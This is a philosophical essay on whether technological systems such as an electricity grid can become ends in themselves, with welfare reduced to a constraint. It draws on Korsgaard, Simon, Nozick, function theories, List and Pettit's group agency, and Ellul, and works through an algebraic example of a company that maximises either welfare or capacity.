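# Can technological systems become ends in themselves, with human welfare as a limit on their growth?

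## What it means for a system to be an end and for welfare to be a limit

Philosophers and social critics have long disputed whether systems built to serve people can come to grow for their own sake. For example, a town might found an electricity company to give households light and heat, and for some years every new generator improves life there. Later the company begins advertising to increase demand and justify building another plant, and the smoke and bills start to offset the benefits of the extra current. The directors keep bills just low enough that voters do not remove them, and the air just clean enough that inspectors do not shut the plant. On one reading, the company still exists to serve the town but does so rather badly. On another, it now exists to expand, and the town's welfare has changed from its purpose into a condition it must meet to keep expanding.

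The case is invented, but critics of technology have applied the second reading to whole societies. Judging whether they are right first requires defining "end", "purpose" and "limit", because each word has more than one sense and people in the dispute easily shift between them.

A technological system means machines together with the organisations, people, money and rules that keep them running and growing. In the town, this includes the generators, wires, engineers, lenders, tariff schedule and exclusive franchise to sell power. The definition has to be this wide because a generator does not grow by itself. The economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, holds that artificial systems have the form they do because goals or purposes have moulded them to their environment. That makes it natural to ask what a system is for, but leaves open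 whose goals moulded it and whether those goals are still at work.

Welfare means how well people's lives go for them. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure, some with getting what one wants, and others with a list of goods such as health and friendship. Nothing below depends on choosing among these theories.

### Final and instrumental value

People value a thing instrumentally when they value it for what it brings about, and it has final value for them when they value it for its own sake. The oldest examples are about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* recounts that in Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates maintains that people who condemn pleasure do so because of its bad consequences, not because they think pleasure is bad in itself.

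Many writers call non-instrumental value "intrinsic". *Intrinsic values*, a University of Hong Kong teaching page, does so and gives "end-in-itself" as another name for it. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that this usage confuses two contrasts. One is between valuing something as an end and valuing it as a means to something else. The other is between intrinsic value, which a thing has from itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from some other source. "Intrinsic" and "instrumental" are therefore not opposites. Her best-known example is a mink coat. People who want one will not exchange it for a plastic parka, even if the parka keeps the cold out better, so they do not want it merely as a means to warmth. Yet hardly anyone would say that the coat would have its value regardless of people's interests or the weather.

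Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the two contrasts but revises them. A man may value his wedding ring because of its association with his marriage. He then values it neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so valuing a thing "for the sake of something else" is broader than valuing it as an instrument. Penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anybody knew of it, so a thing can have instrumental value that nobody is aiming at. The second revision matters for the electricity company. If the directors have come to care about expansion for its own sake, the plant may still heat houses very well. But their reason for building it has changed, and so has what they will do when they must choose between heating houses and expanding the plant.

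Langton also mentions the miser, who values money for its own sake although it has only instrumental value. The critics' picture of a technological society is roughly this miser on a large scale. The comparison assumes that valuing a thing as an end cannot make it worth having, which philosophers dispute. G. E. Moore held that the goodness of an end does not depend on anyone's interest in it. Korsgaard defends what she takes to be Kant's view, that rational choice can make a thing good. If she is right, a people who rationally chose a great power network as one of their ends might have given it real value, and it would be unfair to call them misers. Langton agrees with the analytic part of Korsgaard's work but disagrees sharply with this part, because she thinks choice alone cannot account for objective value.

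People can value a system for its own sake without claiming that its wires and turbines have intrinsic value. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) sets out the thesis, which it finds in Korsgaard and others, that some final values are not intrinsic. A dress can matter for its own sake just because Princess Diana owned it. Similarly, a town could value its power station for its own sake because the townspeople built it together after a flood. That value would be final, but it would come from the station's history. Korsgaard's later manuscript, *Natural History of the Good* (2025), limits such claims. It argues that everything good must be good for someone, and that being good for someone explains a thing's goodness. On that view, a power station that was good for nobody would not be good at all, however much its builders admired it. A follower of Moore would deny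 that a thing's goodness depends on its being good for someone.

Kant uses "end in itself" in yet another sense. In the ordinary sense, an end in itself is anything that somebody pursues for its own sake, such as a tune, a win at chess or a bigger plant. When Kant writes, in a line Langton quotes, that "rational nature exists as an end in itself", he means that persons have absolute worth and that nobody may ever treat them merely as a means. An ordinary end is something to bring about or have more of, whereas a person, in Kant's sense, already exists, and her existence rules out certain ways of treating her without implying that there should be as many persons as possible.

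In a later essay on Kant's Formula of Humanity, Korsgaard sums up her reconstruction of the argument. Humanity, meaning the capacity to set ends by rational choice, is the condition on which all other value depends, so people must value it. She also reports that readers have asked why the condition of all value should itself be valuable. This is a fair objection to Kant's reason for giving persons this standing, but it does not affect the difference between the two senses.

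The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) draws the difference without Kantian premises. It distinguishes valuing an object for its own sake from treating it as an object of ultimate concern, which means having reasons to act on its behalf. An owner can value a memento for its own sake, but nobody protects a memento for the memento's benefit, as people do with a child. A technological system becomes an end in itself in the ordinary sense if people value it for its own sake, and this does not imply that they have reasons to act on its behalf.

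### Three claims that sound alike

Even in the ordinary sense, "the system has become an end" can be a claim about people, organisations or the system itself, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The claim about people is that they come to value the system for its own sake. This is a claim about attitudes, and Korsgaard's coat suggests how to examine it. Offer the engineers a programme of home insulation that would keep every household as warm as the next plant would, at half the cost and with no smoke. If they accept, they wanted the plant as a means. If they turn it down, and would turn down any other substitute, they want the plant for something besides warmth. (It might be salary or prestige, of course, so one refusal does not settle the matter.)

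The claim is that organisations act as if they valued the system for its own sake, which can be true even when no individual in them does. The manager wants promotion, the lender wants the loan repaid, and the engineer wants interesting work. Together, these aims produce a company that builds whenever it can. *Ends and Means in Planning*, an essay by the political scientist Edward Banfield, starts from the usual model of rational choice, in which an actor oriented towards ends selects the means to them, and notes that the actor may be a person or an organisation. The model is useful for predicting what the company will do next. The evidence for it is in the company's budgets and decisions, regardless of how the directors feel about turbines.

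The claim about the system itself is that it has an end of its own, beyond the ends of the people in it. This claim needs much more support than the one about organisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in a discussion of action, explains that when a spider walks across a table, the spider directs its own legs, and the movements have a purpose for the spider. To say the same of the grid, one would have to identify something other than the directors, the shareholders or the company as a legal entity for which expansion is a purpose. Whether something without a mind could qualify is a separate, hard question. Evidence for the claim about organisations does not establish the claim about the system, so a critic who shows that the company builds at every opportunity has not shown that the grid "wants" to grow.

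### Objective and constraint

The distinction between an objective and a constraint lets us state exactly what it would mean for welfare to become a limit. An objective is the quantity a decision-maker tries to make as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that a choice has to meet, with no further credit for exceeding it. *Goals and Constraints*, a chapter in a book on management control, describes the textbook arrangement, in which a manager maximises a single objective function while meeting constraints that somebody has specified beforehand.

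Let x be the capacity that the company builds and W the welfare of the townspeople, and suppose that

W = 10x − x².

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 10x stands for the benefits of power, which rise in proportion to capacity. The term x² stands for smoke, bills and lost land, which rise more than proportionally.

Under a welfare programme, the board maximises W. A small addition to capacity changes welfare at the rate 10 − 2x, which is positive below x = 5 and negative above it, so the board builds 5 and W is 25. Under an expansion programme, the board maximises x and treats welfare as a constraint, with a floor of 16. W equals 16 at x = 2 and x = 8 and is higher in between, so the board builds 8 and W is 16. A board that follows the expansion programme can truthfully say that it never lets welfare fall below the agreed standard.

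Then the technology improves. Each unit of capacity brings more benefit than before, and

W = 14x − x².

Under the welfare programme, the board now builds a capacity of 7, and W rises from 25 to 49. Under the expansion programme, it builds 7 + √33, or about 12.7, and W stays at 16. If it had kept capacity at 8, the same improvement would have raised W from 16 to 48, but the board used the whole gain to add capacity.

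The example gives two tests for telling which programme an organisation is following. The first is whether welfare has fallen to the lowest level that law, custom or the neighbours will allow. The second is who benefits when the technology improves.

The floor test is the weaker of the two. If the technology were worse, with W = 8x − x², the greatest possible welfare would be 16, at x = 4, and both boards would build that amount. A town at the floor may therefore have a well-meaning board and a bad power station. The floor test also requires knowing where the floor is, which is often in dispute, as it is between residents and the builders of data centres. The gain test avoids both problems, since the two boards make the same choice with the worse technology but different choices once it improves.

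Near x = 8 in the original case, one more unit of capacity lowers welfare by about 6, so raising the floor by one unit reduces the expanding board's capacity by about one sixth of a unit. (The exact figure for a floor of 17 is 0.17.) Economists call this the shadow price of the constraint, meaning the amount of the objective that a decision-maker gives up when the condition becomes slightly stricter. It is also the amount of capacity the board would gain if the condition were slightly laxer, so it is some guide to how hard the company will lobby for that change. After the improvement, the shadow price drops below one eleventh. Protecting welfare then takes less capacity, but the expanding board still provides only the 16 units it has to.

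A strict enough regulator can make a company that cares only about expansion behave like one that cares only about the town. With the original technology, a floor of 24 leaves the expanding board at x = 6, and a floor of 25 leaves it at x = 5, the level that maximises welfare. This lasts only until the technology improves. With W = 14x − x² and the floor still at 25, the expanding board builds about 11.9 while the welfare board builds 7. The regulator would have to raise the floor to 49 to make the two boards build the same amount, and raise it again after every later improvement.

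Neither test helps when a shortage keeps the system small. Suppose that the company has only enough money or copper to build 4 units. Both boards then build 4, and W is 24, so growth alone cannot show which programme an organisation is following. The gain test fails too, because both boards still build 4 after the improvement, W rises to 40 under either, and the townspeople receive the whole gain. The boards choose differently only beyond x = 5, where additional capacity begins to reduce welfare. A young and useful system may spend much of its history below that point. A critic who later says that the company's purpose changed could therefore be mistaken about the date, because the company may have been expanding for the sake of expansion from the start, when nobody had reason to mind. The opposite mistake is also possible, since an old purpose can persist. The political theorist Langdon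 Winner remarked that the purpose for which people first built a system can restrain its growth.

The algebra also does not show whether capacity has final value. A board may maximise capacity to increase profit, and want the profit to fund its owners' retirement. Capacity is then the objective in every decision the board makes, but its value is still instrumental. The worked example is evidence about how organisations act, but we would need other evidence to establish people's reasons or whether the system has any end of its own.

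### Benefits that lie in the future

So far W has counted only present welfare. Builders of large systems usually reply to their critics that most of the benefit is still to come, and they can be right. Suppose that each unit of capacity built today will bring 6 units of welfare later. Total welfare is then 10x − x² + 6x, or 16x − x², which is greatest at x = 8. A board that cares only about welfare will therefore build 8 units, which leaves present welfare at 16. These figures are the same as the expansion programme's, so an observer who counts only present welfare will wrongly accuse this board of pursuing expansion for its own sake.

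Another board might expect no future benefits but value capacity for its own sake, and be willing to give up 6 units of welfare for one more unit of it. Like the far-sighted board, it would maximise 10x − x² + 6x. The far-sighted board includes 6x as a forecast of future benefits, while this board includes it as the final value of capacity, so the formula alone doesn't show which board is using it. Both boards build 8. When the technology improves, both build 10, and present welfare rises to 40.

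| What the board does | With W = 10x − x² | With W = 14x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises W | x = 5, W = 25 | x = 7, W = 49 |
| Maximises x, with W at least 16 | x = 8, W = 16 | x ≈ 12.7, W = 16 |
| Maximises W + 6x, as a forecast or as a final value | x = 8, W = 16 | x = 10, W = 40 |

So the gain test still identifies the pure expansion programme, under which present welfare does not rise at all, but it cannot distinguish a board that builds for future benefits from one that values capacity for its own sake. The two boards respond differently when expected benefits fall. Suppose that, with the original technology, new evidence cuts the expected future benefit from 6 per unit to 2. The far-sighted board now maximises 12x − x² and wants only 6 units, which would bring present welfare to 24. The board that values capacity for its own sake has no reason to change its choice and stays at 8 units.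 When builders justify lower present welfare by pointing to later benefits, it is therefore useful to ask what finding would lead them to build less. If they can name none, the forecast is not affecting their decision.

Forecasts do the most damage when they count towards the welfare floor. Suppose the expanding board can meet its floor of 16 by adding present and future welfare together. It can then build about 14.9 units. Present welfare falls to about minus 74, and promised benefits of about 90 make up the difference. The board has met its constraint on paper, but the people whose welfare has fallen get only a prediction in return, and the board itself may well have made it.

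### Goals as sets of constraints

Simon would have objected to much of this. In his 1964 article "On the Concept of Organizational Goal", he doubted that decisions in organisations usually aim at a single goal. An acceptable course of action has to satisfy a whole set of requirements, and people pick one, largely arbitrarily, and call it the goal. His example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. One can say that the aim is to minimise cost, with nutrition as a constraint, or that the aim is an adequate diet, with cost as something to hold down. Simon thought the whole set of requirements best deserved to be called the goal.

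The idea appears throughout his other work. *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, Simonsen's summary of Simon's book, includes both goals and moral and legal constraints among the value premises of a decision. Its example is a park foreman who tries to meet legal and social standards for appearance, cleanliness and recreational use, given facts such as budgets and unit costs. It would be odd to call one of those standards the park's real purpose and the others merely limits on it.

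If Simon is right, the critics' complaint seems to be about wording. In his view, welfare was always one requirement among several, along with solvency and a reliable supply. Calling it a constraint instead of a goal means only that people now mention a different requirement first.

The objection works against anyone who reads an organisation's purpose off its charter, and it should make us slow to speak of "the" goal of a large company. But the two programmes still differ. Both boards care about capacity and welfare, and either could write its programme as a list of requirements, but one leaves the town at 49 after the improvement and the other leaves it at 16. Simon's own article helps explain why. He allowed that some constraints are more goal-like than others, namely those that motivate the decision-maman or guide the search for new courses of action, rather than only checking a proposal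 already made. We can therefore look at what the company's planners search for when better technology gives them some slack. If they look for sites for the next plant and consult the welfare figures only to see whether a site will pass, capacity guides the search and welfare is only a check on the results.

Simon's earlier article, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), treats constraints as the "givens" of a decision, which are not themselves objects of rational calculation. Simon includes even the decision-maker's order of preference among outcomes, so "constraint" has a broader meaning for him than in the worked example. Once a floor becomes a given, the planners check only whether the plan meets it and no longer ask whether 16 is the right number or whether the town could have more.

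### Constraints that protect more firmly than goals

A thing can keep its standing when it turns from an objective into a constraint, and the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* notes that his book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) opens with the claim that individuals have rights. Nozick argued in the book that rights belong among the constraints on action, not among its goals, and he called them side constraints. He also described a view with the same form as the expansion programme, in which one chooses, among the acts that violate no constraint, the one that does most for the goal.

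Nozick called the view that we should minimise violations of rights a "utilitarianism of rights", and gave an example of what it permits. A mob is about to rampage through part of a town, and punishing an innocent man would calm it. The mob would violate many people's rights and the punishment would violate only one man's, so anyone who aims to minimise violations has to punish him. A side constraint forbids punishing him. Lecture notes from Pomona College apply this to a sheriff who could stop the mob by killing the innocent man. The sheriff may not kill him. He may save the others if he can do so without violating a constraint, but he is not required to save them, so he faces no conflict between duties.

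Suppose the electricity company's next plant needs the land under one family's house. Evicting the family would lower its welfare by 3 units and raise everyone else's by 4 in total. A board following the welfare programme would evict the family, because total welfare would rise by 1. A board whose only goal is to expand, but which may not take a house without its owner's consent, would have to build elsewhere if the family refused. The family is safer with the second board, even though that board doesn't care how the family's life goes.

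That result depends on the kind of constraint. The floor in the worked example is a condition on a total, and a total of 16 is compatible with ruin for one family if the others do well enough. Nozick's constraints protect each person individually. They also differ from a floor that can be lowered when the gain is large enough. In his illustration, someone lends a tool on condition that the borrower not use it in certain ways unless the gain from doing so is large enough. The object is still a tool, even where the condition applies. Only a constraint that nobody may override takes it out of the class of tools in that respect. A welfare floor that officials lower whenever its shadow price gets high enough is like the lender's condition.

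Side constraints have a drawback, as the sheriff's case shows, because they forbid certain acts but don't require anyone to do any good. A company could respect every right that Nozick recognised and still leave half the town without heat, if the people there had no contract with it. Those people could veto some of the company's acts, but they would not have the claim on its efforts that they would have if their welfare were its objective. If their welfare stops being the objective and becomes a total that only has to stay above a low minimum, they lose that claim and gain nothing in return. If their rights had only been weighed in the total and now become inviolable, they gain protection, and whether they are better off overall depends on how much the company was doing for them before.

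Nozick rested the protection on the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain for his own benefit. Sacrificing one member of a society for the others is different, because there is no social entity that undergoes the sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives. He took this from the Kantian principle that individuals are ends and not merely means, so "ends" here has Kant's sense. Not all Kantians accept his use of that principle. In *Nozick's Kantian Roots*, Varden (2026) traces the side constraints to both Kant and Locke, and criticises Nozick's account with arguments from the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant's work of legal and political philosophy.

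*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, a chapter in Bader and Meadowcroft's collection (2011), calls Nozick's discussion brilliant but objects that its inference slides illicitly from "to some extent" to "entirely". The fact that people lead separate lives may well show that something is wrong with adding up their gains and losses as if they were one person's. It takes a further argument to show that no gain to others, however large, could ever justify a loss to one. Without that argument, the family's house is protected against a surplus of 1 and perhaps against a surplus of 100, but at some higher figure the board would be permitted to send the bailiffs.

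## The view that only people have ends

Many philosophers would accept that directors can value an electricity grid's growth for its own sake, and that a company can act as if it did, but deny that growth could be an end for the grid itself. On their view people have ends, and everything else has at most uses. The main argument is short:

1. To have something as an end is to want it, and to choose what one does in the light of beliefs about how to get it.
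2. Only a thing with a mind wants or believes anything.
3. An electricity grid has no mind.
4. Therefore, an electricity grid has no ends.

The argument allows that many animals have ends too, so "only people" is a slight exaggeration. It depends mostly on its first premise. A river reliably reaches the sea, but it never takes a course because that course leads there. If somebody dams it, the water rises until it spills over. A walker who finds the beach road closed looks at her map, and may set off in the opposite direction because the map shows a bridge there. Being at the beach helps explain what she does before she gets there, because she wants to be there and has beliefs about the roads. When a line on the electricity grid fails, the current redistributes itself among the other lines much as water would. The planners at the grid company are the ones who, like the walker, want something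 and have beliefs about how to get it.

Critics of technology often reply that nobody planned the grid as a whole. Suppose households buy enough heaters and ovens to raise demand by 7 per cent a year. Demand then nearly doubles in ten years, and the company doubles its plant to keep up. No household chose the doubling, and perhaps no director did, since each year's addition was small. Nothing else need have chosen it either, just as nothing chooses a traffic jam. The doubling is the combined result of separate choices by owners, officials and buyers. Even Marx's description of the capitalist as the bearer of a process is compatible with this, since a process can have bearers without having a will.

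There is also a moral argument for attributing ends only to people. If the company announces that "demand requires" a second plant, the family next door has nobody to argue with. If it announces that five directors voted for the plant after rejecting a cheaper insulation scheme, the family can ask those directors why they rejected it. On this view, Jacques Ellul's claim that technology develops autonomously would let the directors deny responsibility for their decision.

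The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a closely related thesis, that technology is morally neutral. Heyndels (2023) finds explicit defences of this thesis hard to find and names Pitt's 2014 article "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill" as a clear exception. Pitt grants that people build things with ends in mind, but denies that the builders' values become part of what they build. He argues that values have no empirical marks that an inspector could find in a turbine. As a pragmatist, he thinks values motivate people to act, and nothing motivates a turbine. He also holds that all decision-making involves values, so any values critics detect in a power station can be traced to the decisions of the people who designed, sited and ran it.

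The opponents whom Heyndels describes argue that certain technologies are value-laden because engineers had moral values or immoral purposes in mind when they designed them. This inference needs a further premise about how a designer's purpose becomes part of the product. A cook may bake a cake to humiliate a rival, but inspecting the cake would not reveal that purpose.

The argument that only people have ends doesn't require technology to be value-neutral. *On Guns and other Devices* contrasts the slogan in Pitt's title with the idea that devices have implications for values and ways of life, since a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. That idea seems right, and it counts against neutrality on some readings, but it doesn't show that a gun has an end. A speed bump favours pedestrians over motorists by slowing drivers who would rather not slow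 down. Someone could reasonably call it value-laden for that reason, even though it has no ends of its own.

### How cyclists decided what the air tyre was for

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the history of the bicycle. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) treat both scientific facts and technological artefacts as social constructs. They start from a rule in the sociology of science that true and false beliefs need the same kind of explanation. In their example, a sociologist cannot explain belief in X-rays by the fact that X-rays exist, and belief in N-rays, which do not exist, by the prejudices of physicists. Applied to machines, the rule means that sociologists cannot say the modern bicycle won because it worked better, since people disagreed about what a bicycle had to do to work.

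*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* identifies several groups with a view of the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, including its producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people opposed to cycling. A group is relevant if its members explicitly give the machine a meaning. The young athletes saw the high saddle as a chance to show off their nerve, while others mainly saw the danger of falling from it. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility, and they call the process that ends such disagreements closure.

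The air tyre shows how closure can change a technology's purpose. According to *The Social Construction*, a set of university notes on the case, Dunlop thought the tyre was the best solution to vibration. Few people liked it, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and vibration didn't bother sporting cyclists. The tyre then proved to be fast, which won over the groups that mattered. They accepted it as a way to go faster, though it had been offered as a way to reduce vibration. After 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had a diamond frame and air tyres.

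It is hard to say what end the tyre itself could have had, since the rubber stayed much the same when cyclists changed their minds about what it was for. The case also suggests why a technology can seem to have been heading towards its final design all along. Once everyone takes that design for granted, people forget the earlier disagreements about its purpose.

Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, describe the approach as agency-centred, with social groups as the agents. They also report its premise that artefacts are underdetermined, meaning that a different design could have resulted. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions whether the approach deals adequately with the group conflicts that are supposed to drive development. A family living beside a power station may give it a very explicit meaning without affecting its design. Cyclists decided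 that speed mattered most, but whether the tyre was fast did not depend on their decision. People's freedom to choose a machine's purpose depends on what the machine can do, which may surprise them. These points do not show that the tyre has an end of its own, but they make "people decided" a less complete explanation than it first appears.

### Purposes without minds

The first reply is that an effect can help to explain a thing's existence even if nobody wanted that effect. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed an account of this kind in 1973. By his definition, which Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) quote from a later book, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping is a consequence of their being there, though nobody had to want it.

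The definition is too broad. In a counterexample from Christopher Boorse, a hose in a laboratory leaks chlorine, and the gas knocks out the scientist who was about to mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, but knocking out scientists is not its function. To exclude such cases, later writers required a history of selection, which the leak lacks. On their account, a heart has the function of pumping because earlier hearts pumped and natural selection favoured the animals that had them.

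Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, extends the idea to artefacts, words and customs. Roughly, an item can have a proper function F in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items that did F, and exist because they did. Or a device whose function is F may have produced the item as its normal means of doing F, in which case the item's function is "derived". Because both kinds of function depend on history, a thing can have a function it cannot perform, as a broken can opener does. A molecule-for-molecule double of a person, formed by accident, would have a heart-like organ with no function. Millikan accepts this and compares the double to fool's gold.

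On this account, the electricity company's rules can have a purpose that nobody intended. Imagine a tariff rule that guarantees a return on every generator a company builds. Aldermen in town after town adopt it because they think it will lower bills, but it spreads because companies with the rule grow, buy up their neighbours and bring it with them. Each new copy then exists because earlier copies produced growth, so growth is a proper function of the rule. Lowering bills may also be a function, derived from the aldermen's intentions. The rule would then have two purposes, which could conflict.

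This helps the critics of technology, but it also holds them to a demanding standard of proof. They must show that people or companies copied the rule because of the growth it produced, not just that growth occurred. Millikan gives the example of clouds, which produce rain in the water cycle but do not have rain as their purpose. A grid could likewise drive economic growth without having growth as its purpose. The first grid of its kind also has no ancestors, so it could only have functions derived from the people who built it.

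Mossio and colleagues object that selected-effect theories define a trait's function by its past and leave out what the trait contributes now. Their own account starts from things that keep themselves going. A candle flame keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion, vaporises wax and draws in oxygen, and these conditions keep the flame alight. They call this circle "organisational closure", a different sense of "closure" from the settling of a dispute about bicycles. They hold that the flame's conditions of existence are norms for its activity, because it would go out if it behaved otherwise. Its ingredients still have no functions, because they all contribute to a single pattern and one cannot tell their contributions apart.

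On this account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the system's organisation, that organisation helps to produce and maintain the part, and the system has distinct parts that contribute in different ways. Hearts meet all three conditions. Oxygen helps to maintain an animal, but the animal does not produce it, so Mossio and colleagues call it useful but not functional.

Their account concerns organisms, but its conditions can also be applied to the company. The billing office brings in the money that keeps the company running, the company staffs and houses the office, and other departments do other work, so billing has a function. The townspeople's willingness to pay is at first more like oxygen for an organism, since the company needs it but does not produce it. That could change once the company starts advertising electric ovens, because the company then helps produce the demand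 that keeps it running. Part of the town's demand would then have a function in the company, as billing does.

Yet this account yields a norm of survival, not growth. A flame that stays the same size all evening has done everything its organisation requires. To derive expansion from self-maintenance, one would have to show on financial grounds that the company cannot last without growing, perhaps because of its debts or its rivals. The account may also apply too widely. Justin Garson has objected that closure occurs in many simple systems that nobody would ordinarily call alive.

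### Groups with judgements of their own

Another reply is that having ends does require beliefs and desires, but that individuals are not the only ones who can have them. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), argue that an organised group can form its own judgements and preferences and act on them. Their central example is the discursive dilemma, which can arise on a board of only three directors.

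Ames, Boyd and Cole must decide whether to build a plant. They agree that the company should build it if there is demand for the power and the costs are acceptable, and not otherwise.

| Director | Is there demand? | Are the costs acceptable? | Should the company build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Cole | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the board votes only on the conclusion, it will not build, and a lender who reads the minutes will see that the refusal contradicts the board's findings. If the board binds itself to its votes on the premises, it will build, even though Boyd and Cole both judge that it shouldn't. A board that has to answer to lenders and courts, and account for its earlier resolutions, has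 good reason to bind itself this way.

The pattern is not very rare. If each director were independently equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on demand and cost, 6 of the 64 possible boards, or about 9 per cent, would face the dilemma. The figure approaches 25 per cent as boards get larger. Real directors talk to each other and read the same reports, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

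List and Pettit also proved a general result about procedures that accept every consistent combination of members' judgements, count all members equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition. When the propositions are connected like the three in the table, any such procedure will sometimes leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete judgements. To avoid this, a group must let its judgement on one matter depend on what its members think about others. So the board's view on building cannot always be inferred from the directors' views on building alone.

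Somebody who believes that only people have ends can answer that the votes and the voting rule together fix the decision, and that people supplied both. List and Pettit would agree, since they do not think a group contains anything beyond its members and their organisation. They reject the simpler idea that the company's will is a tally of its members' wills on the same question. Individuals can also take back control. If Boyd sees where the vote is heading, she can vote against the finding that there is demand, even though she believes there is, and the proposal for the plant will fail.

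The dilemma weakens the argument from responsibility too. After the premise-based vote, Boyd and Cole can truthfully say that they were against building, and Ames can say that he was only one of three. List and Pettit argue that if we could hold only individuals responsible, sometimes nobody would adequately answer for a wrong. Holding the company responsible as well need not excuse any director, and it may encourage the directors to change the procedure.

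All of this concerns the company, which has a board and keeps minutes. The electricity system also includes households, lenders, equipment makers and inspectors, who never meet and have no procedure for reaching a common view. Anyone claiming that the whole system is a group agent would need to show where it forms and corrects its judgements.

### Technology as a self-referential system

The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that society consists of communications and that human beings are part of its environment. In his account, law and the economy are function systems, each of which produces its operations from its earlier ones. Law, for example, sorts whatever reaches it into legal and illegal, and a court decision leads to further court decisions. He called this self-production autopoiesis. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the autonomy of technology*, argues that technology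 can be viewed as a system of this kind, autonomous from people and from the other function systems.

Luhmann himself did not think so and, as Lovasz acknowledges, placed technology in society's environment, alongside nature. He singled out "high technology", whose risks become known only in use, and held that people can manage those risks only with additional technology. A nuclear reactor, for example, needs safety systems, which in turn need monitoring. This is a plausible mechanism of growth, but engineers and regulators carry out every step for reasons of their own.

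Other writers went further. André Reichel, whose 2011 study Lovasz discusses, proposed that technology has its own binary code, "work/fail", and that engineers can only "irritate" the system, which responds according to its own operations. Eliana Herrera-Vega used the Deepwater Horizon oil accident of 2010 as an example. The accident was a loss in economic terms, a scandal in political terms and a dispute in legal terms. On her account, none of these descriptions captures the event, and those in charge could deal with it only by deploying more technology.

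The air tyre is a problem for Reichel's code. Whether the tyre worked depended on what cyclists wanted it to do, and they settled that after it was in use. If "work" means "does what the users want", then every application of the code refers to human ends, and technology is not closed in the way Reichel needs. If it means only "keeps running", the code applies to a turbine whatever anyone thinks, but the fact that one turbine keeps running does not create a preference for building a second.

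Lovasz recognises that those who believe technology is autonomous bear the burden of proof, and quotes Pitt on the point. Pitt argued in 1987 that if technology is a product, we have no reason to think it is beyond our control unless it has some property besides being a thing we manipulate. Lovasz finds that property partly in unpredictability and partly in the way technology absorbs everything around it. Unpredictability is not enough to show autonomy, since the weather is also unpredictable. Pitt's argument also has a gap, because nobody manipulates an electricity system as a carpenter does a hammer. Thousands of people each control a small part of it, so a system under "our control" may be one that no person or group controls as a whole. Even if a system is out of control in this sense, it may not have ends of its own.

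### A function, a goal and a good

The replies establish less, or something different, when one separates functions, goals and goods. A thing's function is what it is supposed to do. Its goal is a state it tends to bring about by adjusting its behavior when something gets in the way. It has a good that matters morally if things can go well or badly for it in a way that gives others a reason to care about it for its own sake.

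A can opener has a function but no goal, because it doesn't try another grip when one fails. Goals come in weaker and stronger forms. Automatic controls on a European power grid bring its frequency back towards 50 cycles a second after a disturbance. Under cybernetic theories, this would count as pursuing a goal, but Mossio and colleagues report the objection that such theories cannot distinguish goal-directed systems from ones that merely settle into equilibrium, like a marble in a bowl. A board that finds one site unavailable, compares the alternatives and picks another has a goal in the stronger sense.

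| Reply | Function | Goal | Good that matters morally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects | Yes, for parts, rules and designs with the right history | Not from the history alone | No |
| Self-maintenance | Yes, for distinct parts that the system helps to produce | Continued existence, in a weak sense | Only if continued existence is itself good |
| Group agency | Not what the theory is about | Yes, for a group organised to judge and act | Not from agency alone |
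| Self-referential technology | A code for sorting operations, if Reichel is right | Not without a further argument | No |

Self-maintenance comes closest to the last column, because the flame's activity affects whether it keeps burning. But blowing out a candle doesn't wrong it. Critics have raised a version of this objection to Peter McLaughlin's related theory of functions, which they say depends on a value judgement that persistence is the only good of living systems. Without some such judgement, we can't infer whether a thing ought to last from what it needs in order to last.

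List and Pettit do not infer moral standing from agency either. They treat companies as agents and even as persons of a sort, but hold that the rights we give them should depend on what is good for individuals. Suppose that the electricity company closes, every employee finds better work, and another supplier keeps every house warm at a lower price. Someone who thought the company had a good of its own would have to say that the closure was still a loss to the company. The directors may be sorry that it closed, but their sorrow is already part of their own welfare.

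## The view that technique follows its own course

A technology could develop in a direction that nobody chose, even if it had no ends of its own. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and historian of law, gave the fullest account of how this could happen. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1954) argued that people in modern societies adopt whichever method works best, adjust their purposes to it, and then need further methods to cope with the results. The book attracted little attention in France at first. Aldous Huxley recommended it to an American research centre in 1961, and an English translation followed in 1964.

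### What Ellul meant by technique

Ellul defines technique as the totality of methods, in every field of human activity, that people have arrived at rationally and that are absolutely efficient for a given stage of development. Machinery is only its most visible part. The term also covers card indexes, economic planning, police work, propaganda and medicine, and Ellul's examples range from shaving to the Normandy landings.

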